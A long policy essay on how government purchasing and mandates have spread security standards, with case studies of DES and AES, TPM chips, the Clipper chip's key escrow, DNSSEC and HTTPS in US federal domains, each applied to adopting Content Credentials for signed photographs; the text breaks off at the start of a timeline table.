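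DES eventually became too weak, as Hellman had warned. NIST chose its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through a public process that drew on cryptographers outside government, and approved it for federal use in November 2001. Like DES, AES is free to use. In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) used a survey of encryption users and developers to estimate the combined benefits of AES and the federal validation programmes. The results depend greatly on how far they are extrapolated. The most conservative ratio of benefits to costs is 29 to 1. For the 169 respondents, the benefits were worth $8.9 billion against costs of $127 million, or about 70 to 1. For the whole economy, the estimated benefits were $250 billion, CyberScoop's headline figure, and the ratio was 1,976 to 1.

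The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thinks the benefits of a trusted common algorithm far outweigh its cost, but he doubts the estimate that AES brought billions of dollars in benefits. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), he argues that without AES, cryptographers would have come up with other replacements for DES that people would have accepted. AES also had an easier start than DES, because by 2001 companies were used to buying encryption and NIST only had to persuade them to change the algorithm. Content Credentials are in the position of DES in 1977, so the AES figures are of little use for working out how to start a market.

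### A chip that computer makers had already adopted

The TPM is a small processor, usually fixed to a computer's main circuit board, that holds keys, passwords and certificates where malicious software can't easily reach them. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, writes its specification. The TPM is best known for guarding the key to an encrypted disk. If a thief moves the disk to another machine, the key stays in the chip. Windows Vista, which Microsoft was preparing in 2006, included a disk encryption feature called BitLocker that could use a TPM in this way.

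Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the army was about to require a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in all its computers, and that it had bought Dell and Gateway laptops containing the chip that March. The whole Defense Department followed on 3 July 2007, after thefts and losses of government laptops holding personal data. Its *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required a TPM of version 1.2 or higher in every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld computer "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a machine without the chip when the technology was available had to justify it in writing.

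This was a firm purchasing requirement from a very large customer, but it came late. A month later, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) described the chip as built into virtually all computers shipped to corporate and government customers. The Department of Defense's own guide to the new policy, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), explains that the chip was easy to buy and in most cases standard on new equipment. The rule could hardly have raised the share of machines with a TPM in the department's part of the market, because that share was already close to 100%.

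Manufacturers may have added the chip partly because they expected military demand, since the army's plans were public in 2006. But they also had a reason that applied to every business customer, because Microsoft was building software that used the chip. A company that encrypted its laptops gained protection against theft even if no other company did, so none had to wait for others to adopt it. The chip had rivals, including encryption programs that ran without it and Seagate hard drives with built-in encryption. The requirement may have helped keep the chip on the motherboard while customers were still deciding whether they wanted it, though there is no direct evidence of this.

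### Buying the chip and using it

The Defense Department's policy shows how a feature can be present in nearly every machine and still go unused. Staff had to encrypt any data on laptops and memory sticks unless the department had cleared it for public release. The government negotiated contracts for encryption products, with discounts of up to 85% for large orders, and the department asked its branches to report progress towards deadlines for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% completion. The policy also required new machines to contain a TPM, but it did not require anybody to use it.

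The department explained that "many future software products" would use the chip. In the meantime, staff were not supposed to use BitLocker, the feature Microsoft had designed around it, because BitLocker had not passed FIPS 140-2, the federal validation tests for encryption. For a while, therefore, the department required the chip but ruled out the best-known program that relied on it. The choice was defensible, because adding a chip to thousands of laptops later is harder than installing a program, and the department did not ask its branches to refit old machines.

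Private companies had their own reasons not to use the chip, though evidence on how many used it before Windows 11 is limited and anecdotal. Ali (2007), in *New DoD encryption mandate*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, mentions an unnamed large company whose strategy for the TPM was to ignore it. The company would have needed extra software to back up and move the keys stored in the chip in case a motherboard failed. In another post, Ali complained that BitLocker came only with certain editions of Vista and had no central management. These are one person's observations from Vista's first year, and use surely grew as the software improved.

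By November 2024, 17 years later, most business computers had a TPM, according to the NSA (2024), and the Defense Department required one for many devices that hold user credentials or stored data. Yet in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), the agency was still urging the department to use the chip for tasks it did not require, such as checking that a computer's hardware is what the manufacturer shipped. For that check, somebody has to keep a record of the expected hardware and compare each machine with it, whereas disk encryption needs only the owner's computer.

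Microsoft did the most to make the chip a condition of ordinary computing when it required a TPM for Windows 11 in 2021. It could do this because it controlled the operating system most PC owners wanted. It also helped that many suitable machines were already in use, partly because of years of government and corporate buying.

### Secure hardware in cameras

A camera that signs its pictures needs something much like a TPM to keep its private key from being copied, since anyone who extracted the key could sign a fake as if the camera had taken it. Like a laptop's TPM, this hardware has to be there from the start, so a government ordering cameras today is also deciding what it will be able to prove in several years. The Defense Department's approach makes sense here, because a state that buys signing hardware before much software uses it will have cameras ready when a phone maker or platform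 decides to support signatures.

The incentives for content authentication are weaker, though. A TPM protects the laptop owner who pays for it from thieves, while the secure chip in a camera protects other people from an owner who might sign something false. A newspaper or police force may want to offer that assurance, but an ordinary buyer gets little from it. Phone makers therefore lack the incentive that led computer makers to add TPMs without being asked.

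The number of products available is also a poor measure of progress. C2PA's conformance tests, like NIST's validations, show that a product's feature works, but not how many customers have turned it on. A signature also has to survive editing and uploading before any reader can check it, whereas a key in a laptop never has to leave it. A supplier could fulfill a contract for cameras "supporting Content Credentials" even if those cameras never signed a published picture.

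A better contract could follow the Defense Department's use of deadlines for encryption. A press office could set dates by which half, then three quarters, then all of its published pictures must carry a credential that an outsider can check, and test this by downloading the pictures from its own website. DES suggests that agencies could also start with the media they receive. The Treasury was a party to the payments it wanted to protect, so it could insist on end-to-end authentication. An agency that pays contractors for repairs could likewise require signed photographs of the finished work and refuse unsigned ones. Every contractor would then have a reason to sign, and the agency would check the signatures.

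## The Clipper chip

Banks wanted DES and computer makers wanted the TPM whether or not the US government did. In 1993 the government tried the harder task of creating a market for a security product that had no private customers, the Clipper chip. The chip scrambled telephone calls but let the authorities unscramble them. This failed attempt is probably the clearest case of a seeding purchase in the history of computer security.

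In September 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a small box that plugs in between a telephone and its handset and encrypts the call if the other person has one too. The first model used DES and cost about half as much as the secure telephones federal agencies were buying. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who then worked for AT&T, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a post on Flickr, that the government persuaded the company to replace DES with a chip from the NSA and agreed in return to buy many of the devices.

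William Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, set out the plan in a February briefing for the National Security Council. AT&T would make 9,000 devices for the government by 1 April, at about $1,000 each, or $9 million in total. The order equaled nine-tenths of the 10,000 devices that AT&T expected to have made by then. The chief candidate for funding was the Justice Department's Asset Forfeiture Super Surplus Fund, which held money confiscated from criminals. The department could use the fund after giving Congress's appropriations committees 15 days' notice.

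President Clinton announced the scheme on 16 April. His directive, which appears in PRIVACY Forum's *Special Issue on "Clipper" Encryption System* (1993), told the Attorney General to buy devices with the forfeiture money and to ask manufacturers to install the chip. It also told the Commerce Secretary to develop a standard within six months that would help agencies buy such devices. The Commerce Department took ten months, approving the Escrowed Encryption Standard in February 1994, and the standard was voluntary even for federal agencies. The Justice Department did buy its 9,000 devices.

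### How the key escrow worked

Escrow normally means leaving something with a third party for the benefit of both sides to a deal, but here the third party held a copy of the customer's key for the benefit of the police. The law professor Michael Froomkin goes through the steps in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996).

Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury. When Alice phoned Bob, their boxes agreed on a session key, used only for that call. Each box then sent the other a string called the Law Enforcement Access Field. To make it, the chip encrypted the session key with its own secret key, added its serial number, and encrypted the result again with a "family key" that was the same in every Clipper chip. The conversation could not start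 until the two chips had exchanged valid strings.

An FBI agent with a warrant to tap Alice's phone could record a call and use the family key to read her chip's serial number. The agent would send that number to NIST and the Treasury with proof of the warrant, get one part of her key from each, combine them to recover the session key, and listen to both sides of the call. The same key, which Alice could not get a copy of herself, would also decrypt all her later calls on that device.

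The chip's encryption method, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key. Such a key has about 16 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit DES key, so Skipjack offered much better protection against guessing. The NSA kept the method secret because publishing it would have let anyone build a device that used Skipjack but left out the access field. For the same reason, the government allowed it only in tamper-resistant chips, not as software.

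### Did officials expect to set a standard by buying?

Congress had given the executive branch no power over private encryption. Froomkin thinks Clipper's supporters therefore tried to rig the market. People who wanted to make secure calls to the government would buy the same device the government used. The growing number of users would attract others, and bulk orders might push the price below anything competitors could match.

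The officials' own words are less explicit. The privacy group EPIC obtained the Sessions briefing under the Freedom of Information Act, but the documents in EPIC's *The Clipper Papers* are heavily censored. In the surviving passages, Sessions justifies the order mainly by police forces' need for cheap secure phones in narcotics investigations. He also writes that the scheme needed "public acceptance" and had to create "a strong perception that it is faultless", which would hardly have mattered if only the police were going to use it. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the government was buying several thousand devices to demonstrate that the technology worked. NIST described the standard's purpose narrowly, as helping federal agencies acquire the devices.

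Clinton's directive told the Attorney General to buy as many devices as it took to give the police secure phones and to protect the government's "ability to conduct lawful electronic surveillance". The criminals the FBI wanted to tap would not be using the Justice Department's phones, so buying them could protect surveillance only by influencing what other people bought.

On the day Clipper was announced, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote that the government would be the first big customer "in order to get a market moving". Senators later assumed in a written question to NIST that the government wanted Clipper to become the de facto industry standard, and asked whether it would abandon the chip if nobody outside government used it. NIST replied that the Clipper standard already protected federal information without hindering wiretaps, and should stay in force.

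*Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly concluded that the standard was part of a long-term strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break. It added that if the standard came to dominate the market, other products could become scarcer or more expensive. So there is good evidence that officials hoped to create a de facto standard, although the plainest descriptions of the plan come from its critics and from Congress.

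### Nine thousand telephones

The order was far too small for that purpose. Stephen Walker (1994), a former NSA and Defense Department official who ran a computer security firm, told a Senate subcommittee that the administration's stated plan was to "flood the market" until the devices were so cheap that everyone would buy one, and he worked out what this would take.

Americans had an estimated 500 million telephones. The government already had about 250,000 secure phones, and one estimate was that AT&T might sell the same number of the new boxes, enough for 0.05% of the country's phones. Walker assumed 5,000 wiretaps a year, so the police would encounter a Clipper phone two or three times a year. He estimated that running the two escrow offices would cost $6 million a year, while NIST's first estimate was $16 million. He considered the escrow cost reasonable only if 25 million phones had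 the chip, which would make it about $24,000 per wiretap of a Clipper phone.

The 9,000 boxes amounted to less than 0.002% of American telephones. It might be fairer to compare them with the 250,000 sales AT&T could hope for, but the government's share of those was only 3.6%. That is well below the 9% tipping point in the example based on Ozment and Schechter's model, which assumes a product that people would want if enough others had it.

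Private buyers did not follow the government's lead. In September 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the standard was largely unpopular outside government and that agencies had not embraced it either. AT&T was the only company to sell a product containing the chip. According to Blaze's Flickr post, the government was the product's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. The post is one insider's recollection, and there seems to be no official count.

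AT&T stopped making the devices in 1996, and Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as already defunct that year. The policy behind it lasted slightly longer. From 1994 the administration promoted versions of escrow that could run in software and let private companies hold the keys, but it abandoned them around the end of 1997. It later announced that it would declassify the chip's algorithms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

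### Why private buyers stayed away

The most obvious objection was to escrow. When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard, 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals replied, almost all of them opposed. The safeguards did little to reassure them. No statute governed the escrow system, so a later administration could change the rules, perhaps without telling anyone. The Attorney General's procedures were also not intended to give people enforceable rights if an escrow agent released a key improperly. When asked whether it might restrict stronger encryption by law, the White House left the question to a policy review.

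AT&T inadvertently tested how much escrow mattered. In August 1993, while it waited for Clipper chips, it released a version of the box with a proprietary algorithm and no escrow. The two versions cost about the same, roughly $1,100 for the Clipper model. If escrow had been the only obstacle, private customers should have bought the version without it in large numbers. Blaze recalls that the government was the only major customer, which suggests they did not, and he blames the price as well as the escrow. Walker doubted that many people would buy such a device even at $50, because they would have so few people to call with it.

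The test is imperfect, though. One of AT&T's alternatives was an exportable model with a 40-bit key, and Blaze heard that its encryption was embarrassingly weak. AT&T no longer sold the original DES model, which buyers had most reason to trust, having recalled it when the government announced Clipper.

AT&T eventually produced five models with different encryption methods, and this incompatibility shrank an already small market. A Clipper device could not make secure calls to models without escrow until a later version could fall back on their methods. The government could have attracted private buyers if many people had needed to make secure calls to it, but few outside law enforcement needed encrypted calls with narcotics squads. At best, the government's order created a closed subnetwork, like those of companies that used IPsec for their own staff.

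Secrecy also mattered, though more for trust than for technical strength. Five outside experts examined Skipjack at the government's invitation, and one, the Georgetown University computer scientist Dorothy Denning, told Congress that the chip was technically sound. Even Walker, who opposed the scheme, was convinced that Skipjack was a very good algorithm. Customers had to take their word for it, whereas anybody could look for flaws in DES. The objection to secrecy was part of the objection to escrow, since the NSA kept the method secret to stop people using it without the access field. The price was a separate problem, because a programmed chip cost only $26.

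In 1994 Blaze showed that users could get around the escrow and keep the encryption. His discovery weakened the police's case for the chip, but if anything it should have made the phone more attractive to people who disliked escrow.

Export markets and free software do more to explain why the policy ended than why the telephones went unsold. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved, including officials, lobbyists and cryptographers. They concluded that the decisive factor was the industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George, formerly of the NSA, disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy.

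Most of the interviewees thought the free encryption program PGP had little influence, because it was too hard for ordinary people to use. Eleven interviews, some with the industry's own representatives, aren't enough to establish which factors mattered most. The administration dropped the policy after AT&T had stopped making the phone, so its reasons for dropping the policy can't fully explain why the phone never sold.

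### What a bigger order might have done

The purchase did change what one manufacturer made, as defenders of state purchasing would hope. AT&T withdrew a working product and built the government's version instead. But the effect was short-lived, because within months the company was offering customers a version without escrow.

A bigger order might have made the phones cheaper, but customers would still have been buying encryption that the government could unlock. A sister product, Fortezza, gives some idea of what a larger order could achieve. It was a plug-in card that encrypted email on a computer and, like Clipper, gave the authorities access through escrow. The Defense Department adopted it for its messaging system, with a projected two million users, more than 200 times the number of telephones in the Clipper order. Froomkin wrote in 1996 that the card had done somewhat better than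 Clipper but was far from dominating the market. Most of the projected users had not yet materialized, and the card also had escrow, so its record doesn't show whether a product that people trusted would have spread from the same base.

Clipper is therefore weak evidence against state purchasing in general, since the government bought very little of it and many people had reason to refuse it however much the government bought. It is stronger evidence about the limits of official endorsement. The government's approval of DES helped persuade banks because outsiders could examine the algorithm, but with Clipper the government asked customers to trust its judgement on a product designed to let it listen to their calls.

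### When users suspect the state

People could resist a provenance system in the same way if they believed it exposed them to the authorities, whatever its actual privacy risks. A Clipper phone sent its serial number with every call in a form that only the authorities were supposed to be able to read, whereas a signed photograph can let anyone read the camera model, time and place.

Content Credentials differ from Clipper in ways that should help. C2PA publishes its standard, so experts can check it for hidden access, and the scheme does not require any government to hold a copy of a camera's private key. But Sessions was right that perception matters as well as design. Someone filming a police officer at a protest probably hasn't read the specification and may turn the feature off.

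Government purchasing could make the suspicion worse. People may be warier of a feature that reaches their phones through police contracts than of one that newspapers asked for first. The risk would grow if a government agency also issued the certificates or ran the online archive that holds copies of manifests. Such an archive would have the same weakness as the escrow offices, because users would have to trust both its current rules and whoever controlled it later. A government that wants to create early demand can buy the cameras and let others issue the certificates and store the manifests.

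The government should also not hold copies of the cameras' private keys, for a reason that the Clinton administration accepted. When it extended escrow to software, it exempted the keys that people use for digital signatures. If someone else holds a copy of such a key, Froomkin argues, the claim that a signature is forged moves "from the incredible to the conceivable". An opposition politician caught on signed video could say that the government had signed a fake, and a minister could say that someone had broken into the government's store of keys and done the same.

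## Signed domain names in the .gov domain

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) are an open standard that protects the internet's directory of addresses. Unlike the Clipper chip, DNSSEC gives the police no special access, so buyers did not have the same good reason to distrust it. In 2008 the White House ordered federal agencies to use DNSSEC, which makes it a good test of whether a government can spread a security standard by example. The agencies were late and made many mistakes, but about 90% of federal domains eventually complied. Most owners of private domain names did not adopt DNSSEC.

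### How signed answers work

When someone types irs.gov into a browser, their computer requests the site's numerical address from a resolver, a server usually run by their internet provider. A root server directs the resolver to the .gov servers, which direct it to irs.gov's own server, which supplies the address. The original design had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. An attacker who got a false answer into a resolver's memory could send the resolver's users to a copy of the site. In August 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how serious the danger was.

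With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its entries with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The owner also sends details of that key to the operator of the level above, who publishes and signs them. *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012), an account from inside NIST, describes the resulting chain of trust. A resolver that already has the root's public key uses it to verify .gov's key, then uses .gov's key to verify irs.gov's key, which in turn verifies the address. If a step fails, the resolver returns an error and the user can't reach the site.

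The key details at the level above work like Alice's published statement that she signs everything. The resolver rejects unsigned answers if those details are present and accepts them otherwise. Checking therefore doesn't cut users off from sites that don't sign, so the extra burden that raised the tipping point to 53% in the earlier example should hardly arise. In this respect, DNSSEC was easier to start adopting than signed email or signed photographs. But it still needed both sites that signed and resolvers that checked, because a signature doesn't protect users whose resolver ignores it.

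### The order and its deadline

Karen Evans, who ran the White House budget office's work on government technology, issued *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008) on 22 August 2008. It gave the operator of .gov until January 2009 to sign the top level and agencies until December 2009 to sign their own .gov domains. An earlier rule had required only first steps, and only for more sensitive systems. Agencies had two weeks to submit a draft plan listing their domains, the people who ran the servers and any obstacles. The budget office would follow their progress through annual security reports, but Evans set no penalty and offered no extra money.

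The order applied only to the government's own systems, but people outside government expected it to have wider effects. In *US government mandates? use of DNSSEC by federal agencies*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Oberman (2008) predicted that the order would put pressure on Verisign, the company that runs .com. He also thought agencies would obey because the budget office could withdraw their funding.

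Several organisations then counted how many had.

| Date | Who counted or reported | What they counted | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | NIST | Federal domains | Under 30% |
| September 2010 | Internet Identity, a security company | 1,185 federal domains | 38% |
| July 2011 | General Services Administration | .gov domains | 50% |
| August 2011 | General Services Administration | Federal websites | 23% |
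| March 2012 | Secure64, a software company | 359 agencies | 57% |
| March 2012 | Department of Homeland Security | About 1,700 federal domains | 54% |
| October 2014 | NIST | 1,393 federal domains | About 82% |
| End of 2016 | Internet Society, a non-profit body | Tested .gov domains | 88% |
| 2020 | Researchers citing NIST | About 1,200 federal domains | About 90% |

The apparent collapse in the summer of 2011 is almost certainly not real. Both figures came from Lee Ellis, who managed .gov for the General Services Administration. In July he told a conference that the share had been stuck at 50% for a year, according to Route Fifty's *Government's 'orphan websites' could be stalling .gov security*. A few weeks later he gave a Nextgov reporter the lower figure, which appeared in *Most federal websites fail to install add-ons for thwarting site redirects*. Neither article explains the difference.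 For the lower figure, he may have used another list or counted only sites where DNSSEC fully worked.

The other figures differ partly because outsiders cannot always verify a signed domain. Route Fifty's *DNSSEC spreads slowly through government domains* reported that 20 of the 441 signed domains in the 2010 study were set up so badly that their signatures failed. Route Fifty's *Agencies way behind in using DNSSEC to secure .gov domains* reported that 205 of the 359 agencies had signed in March 2012, but only 161 of them, or 45% of the total, had completed the chain by passing their key details to .gov. The Homeland Security count for that month, which Rose reports, included only domains with a complete chain. It counted domains rather than agencies, so the two March figures are not comparable even though they look alike.

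Nobody had a complete list of federal domains. Internet Identity found 1,185 and thought there might be 800 more, while the government's list had 868. *DNSSEC Deployment in the .gov TLD* (Rose, 2014) puts the total at 1,393, down from more than 1,700, after a campaign to close unnecessary websites. Of these, 82% were signed, or about 1,140, compared with 910 in March 2012. If the total had stayed near 1,700, the signed share would have been about 67%, so roughly half of the increase in that share since 2012 came from deleting domains.

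An outside test broadly supports the later figures. ITIF, a Washington think tank, tested 297 popular federal sites in late 2016 and found errors at 30, according to its report *A Closer Look at DNSSEC on U.S. Government Websites*. When it retested those 30 the following March, 21 had no DNSSEC. About half of the 21 belonged to Congress or the courts, which the White House order did not cover.

### Why agencies were late, and what they got wrong

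In April 2011 a council of the agencies' technology chiefs set up the DNSSEC Tiger Team, a group of volunteers, to rescue the effort. Rose, who describes the team's work, attributes part of the delay to poor coordination. Agencies had always managed their own parts of the directory, some with their own staff and others through contractors, so no single set of instructions suited everyone. A Homeland Security manager told the July 2011 conference that some agencies said they had not known about the requirement. Andy Ozment, who had co-written the tipping model described earlier and by then worked at the White House, believed that many unsigned domains belonged to agencies that had forgotten they owned them.

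The government also did not apply the deadline very stringently, Ellis told Nextgov. The usual software was free, so cost was not the main obstacle, but someone had to learn how to manage the keys.

The team wrote training material and set up a private mailing list where administrators could ask awkward questions. Homeland Security began scanning the domains and sending reports weekly to administrators and monthly to agencies' technology chiefs. Rose credits this monitoring with much of the improvement. NIST's daily scans found the following errors in one month of spring 2011, before the monitoring began, and in spring 2012.

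| What went wrong | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| .gov listed a key, but the domain sent no signatures | 41 | 6 |
| The signatures had expired | 21 | 4 |
| .gov listed a key that the domain was not using yet | 6 | 3 |
| The domain had changed its key, but .gov still listed the old one | 3 | 2 |
| The signatures had a date in the future | 1 | 0 |

Most of these errors came from routine maintenance. Directory entries had needed attention only when an address changed, but signatures expire, so administrators had to keep renewing them. Errors rose in late summer and around the winter holidays, when administrators were away. According to Rose's 2012 slides, *DNSSEC Deployment in the .gov TLD*, more than a tenth of signed domains had an error on a typical day early on. Some errors lasted for weeks because hardly anyone was checking the signatures. Federal policy did not require agencies to check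 them until the spring of 2014, more than four years after the deadline for signing.

In January 2012 NASA made a mistake while changing its keys. Comcast was then the only major American internet provider that checked signatures for all its customers, so they could no longer reach nasa.gov. Customers of providers that didn't check noticed nothing. Rose writes that users in such cases complain first on social media and then to their internet provider, so the provider that checks is blamed for someone else's error.

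Experience has not eliminated these errors. By 2014 the administrators who had set up DNSSEC were leaving, and their successors did not know the procedures. In July 2025 such an error disrupted NIST's public time service for almost two days (IANIX, *time.nist.gov DNSSEC Outage*, 2025), even though NIST had written the government's guide to deploying DNSSEC.

Ministries that sign their videos would have similar maintenance to do, since certificates expire and staff leave. A broken signature on nasa.gov made the site temporarily unreachable for some people, but a broken signature on a genuine recording would give anyone who wanted to deny it a technical-sounding reason. Until platforms routinely check credentials, people outside the ministry are unlikely to report the fault.

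### Did anyone follow the agencies?

State and local governments are the nearest thing to a control group, because they can use the same signed .gov domain but the order did not bind them. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) examined the websites of organisations that send out emergency warnings, most of them state and local. Fewer than 10% of their .gov names supported DNSSEC, compared with about 90% of the federal names in NIST's sample. The researchers were surprised because they thought the mandate covered all of .gov. Small counties have fewer technicians than federal departments, so the order doesn't explain the whole gap. But there is little sign that federal agencies' example influenced even the governments closest to them.

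Private owners did no better at signing their domain names. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) reports that about 0.5% of .com names, or 600,000, were signed seven years after the federal deadline. Worldwide, only 7% of names were signed by 2025, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

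Signature checking has spread further, from 8–9% of users in 2014 to about 14% at the end of 2016 and 36% in 2025. These figures mostly reflect decisions by a few large companies rather than by users. Comcast switched on checking for about 18 million customers. When the provider Claro did the same in Brazil in 2015, the national rate rose by about ten percentage points. Google's public resolver, which also checks signatures, served about 14% of the world's users in 2016. None of these companies was acting on a federal order, and there is no evidence that signed .gov names persuaded them.

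Some of this checking is also ineffective. In 2016 about 11% of users had one resolver that checked signatures and a second that didn't. If the first found a bad signature, their computer queried the second and used its answer.

Oberman may have been right about the top of the directory. Its operators signed the root in July 2010 and .com by mid-2011, and verifying a .com name from the root down required both. But Kaminsky's attack gave the operators their own reason to sign at the same time as the White House acted, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed. Douglas Maughan, who directed Homeland Security's cyber security division, saw little demand from customers in 2011. According to Route Fifty's account of his remarks, the government had meant to push the private sector, but over the previous year the private sector had been pulling the government along.

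The federal government was also a tiny part of this market. It had about 1,700 names, roughly 0.002% of the 80 million or so in .com in 2010. That share understates the government's weight, because people visit irs.gov far more often than the average .com site, but government sites would have needed enormous traffic to make checking worthwhile for providers.

### Paying for signatures

Sweden and the Netherlands had much more success by paying registrars to sign names. Registrars buy names wholesale from the registry, the organisation that runs a national domain, and sell them to the public. Many also run their customers' directory servers, so one company can sign hundreds of thousands of names at once.

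Sweden's registry first offered registrars a 2.5% discount on signed names, with almost no effect. When it doubled the discount to 5%, the number of signed .se names rose from 4,000 to 172,000, "literally overnight", according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). Evidently only the larger discount covered the cost of signing for registrars with many customers.

SIDN, the Dutch registry, first tried to raise awareness. It then concluded that the registrars' initial investment was the biggest obstacle, according to slides published by the German internet association eco. It offered €0.20 a year for each signed .nl name, hoping that a few large registrars would sign in bulk and entice the rest. That is about 6% of the €3.40 wholesale price in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019).

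By the end of 2016, registrars had signed about 45% of .nl names. SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* reports that the share later reached 54%, or 3.2 million names. At €0.20 each, that many signatures would cost €640,000 a year. *Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment* reports that about half of .se names were also signed, compared with roughly 1% in .com, .net and .org.

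Discounts probably explain at least part of the higher rates in the Netherlands and Sweden, though their internet industries' unusual interest in security might also have contributed. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) looked at KPN, a Dutch registrar, and Loopia, a Swedish one. Both published signatures for the names they managed in all domains, but KPN passed key details to the level above only for .nl names and Loopia only for .se names. The signatures couldn't be verified without this step, which both companies knew how to do but did only where they got a discount.

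According to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, Norway's registry gave registrars discounts on signed names twice a year for two years and paid for a training course. It also made clear in its contracts that registrars could sign customers' names without asking each customer first.

Researchers at NLnet Labs and their colleagues (2018) asked whether discounts produced good signatures or merely many of them. Only registrars with hundreds of thousands of names could profit from a few cents each, and they might do the minimum. The researchers found errors and weak practices among the signed names. Part of the fault lay with the Dutch scheme. It was supposed to deduct money for errors, but according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*, the original programme did not distinguish correctly signed names from incorrectly signed ones,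 though a later one did.

Voluntary signing was hardly better. The Internet Society reported that in the new generic domains that opened after 2012, where owners got no such reward for signing, only 0.42% of names were signed and about 29% of those had errors. The Dutch registry could at least contact the few registrars responsible for most of the faults. By 2018, a two-year pilot found only 30 validation errors per million lookups.

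Even so, the largest Dutch internet providers did not check signatures, according to The Register's *Dutch name authority* (2018). One of them, KPN, signed .nl names as a registrar and collected the discount, but as an internet provider it did not check signatures because nobody paid it to. Only one in five Dutch providers supported DNSSEC at the time, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). The subsidy had produced many signed names but had not led most providers to check them.

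A government could copy the Swedish method for Content Credentials by paying phone makers or camera app developers, who can switch on signing for millions of people at once. It would reach far more devices that way than by buying its own. But it would probably have to make a separate offer to the platforms and pay only for signatures that outsiders can verify.

### What a signature is worth to its owner

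A website owner who signs a domain name with DNSSEC takes on the upkeep and the risk of an outage, but only visitors whose resolvers check the signatures benefit. Browsers show no symbol for DNSSEC, so visitors can't see whether a site's name is signed, and an online shop wouldn't attract customers by signing.

Encrypted connections also protect most sites, because each site has to show the browser a web certificate for its name. An attacker who sends visitors to the wrong address usually can't produce one, so the browser warns them. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, argues in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (2025) that this makes the added benefit of DNSSEC hard to identify. He found that only 3% of the queries to a large public resolver were for signed names. The most popular sites are mostly unsigned, apparently because their operators fear an outage more than an attack on the directory.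 Some internet providers, including ones in Portugal and South Africa, have turned signature checking off again.

Automation might reduce the upkeep. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, now update key details automatically, which removes the step that often went wrong in .gov. The operator of .com, which has 42% of the world's domain names, would need approval from ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system, to do the same. APNIC expects new technical guidelines to help win that approval. Automation would make signing easier, but visitors would still notice no difference.

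A newspaper deciding whether to sign its photographs is in a similar position. Readers who see a picture on the paper's own website already know who published it, because the web certificate identifies the site, so a content credential adds little there. The credential becomes useful when someone copies the picture to another platform, if that platform keeps the credential and shows it. A bystander who films an event on a phone has no well-known website on which to publish the footage, so a signature would add much more. Bystanders therefore have more to gain from signing than the agencies and news organisations that a government can most easily persuade to start.

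## Web encryption and email authentication in US agencies

DNSSEC gave website owners little that their visitors would notice. Two later orders to US agencies concerned standards that did become common on the private internet. In 2015 the White House budget office told agencies to encrypt their public websites, and in 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told them to authenticate their email. Both times agencies pulled ahead of private companies, and many companies later caught up. Judging by the dates and numbers, the companies seem to have caught up mostly because of gatekeepers rather than spillover from the agencies. Gatekeepers are firms, such as browser makers and mailbox providers, that stand between senders and receivers and can impose conditions on both.

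### Encrypted websites

When a web address begins with https, the browser encrypts the connection and checks that the site has a valid certificate for its name. Without this protection, anyone who controls a network along the way can read or change the page. Browsers have made these checks since the 1990s, so a site that installed a certificate protected all its visitors at once, unlike a site that signed its name with DNSSEC.

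The budget office's memorandum of June 2015 gave agencies until the end of 2016 to serve all their public websites over HTTPS only and to turn on HSTS, a setting that makes a browser always use encryption for that site. *BOD 18-01*, a 2017 Homeland Security directive, credits the memorandum with putting the government ahead of private sites in adopting HTTPS. Compliance was incomplete, though, and the directive again ordered agencies to put every public site on HTTPS, with a new deadline in February 2018, more than a year after the first. It also said that its rules on web security would fix seven of the ten weaknesses that the department's scans found most often on agency networks.

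Some of the progress required no effort from agencies. In 2017 the registry that runs .gov began adding every new federal domain to a list, built into modern browsers, of sites that open only over HTTPS. A new agency site without encryption would not load in those browsers, so its administrators were unlikely to overlook the requirement.

HTTPS use was also growing quickly on the private web. According to Mozilla, Firefox users loaded about 40% of pages over HTTPS at the beginning of 2016, just under half at the beginning of 2017, about two thirds at the end of that year and 77% at the end of 2018. Several possible causes of this growth date from around the same time as the federal rule.

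| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | The card companies' joint security standard obliges merchants to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks |
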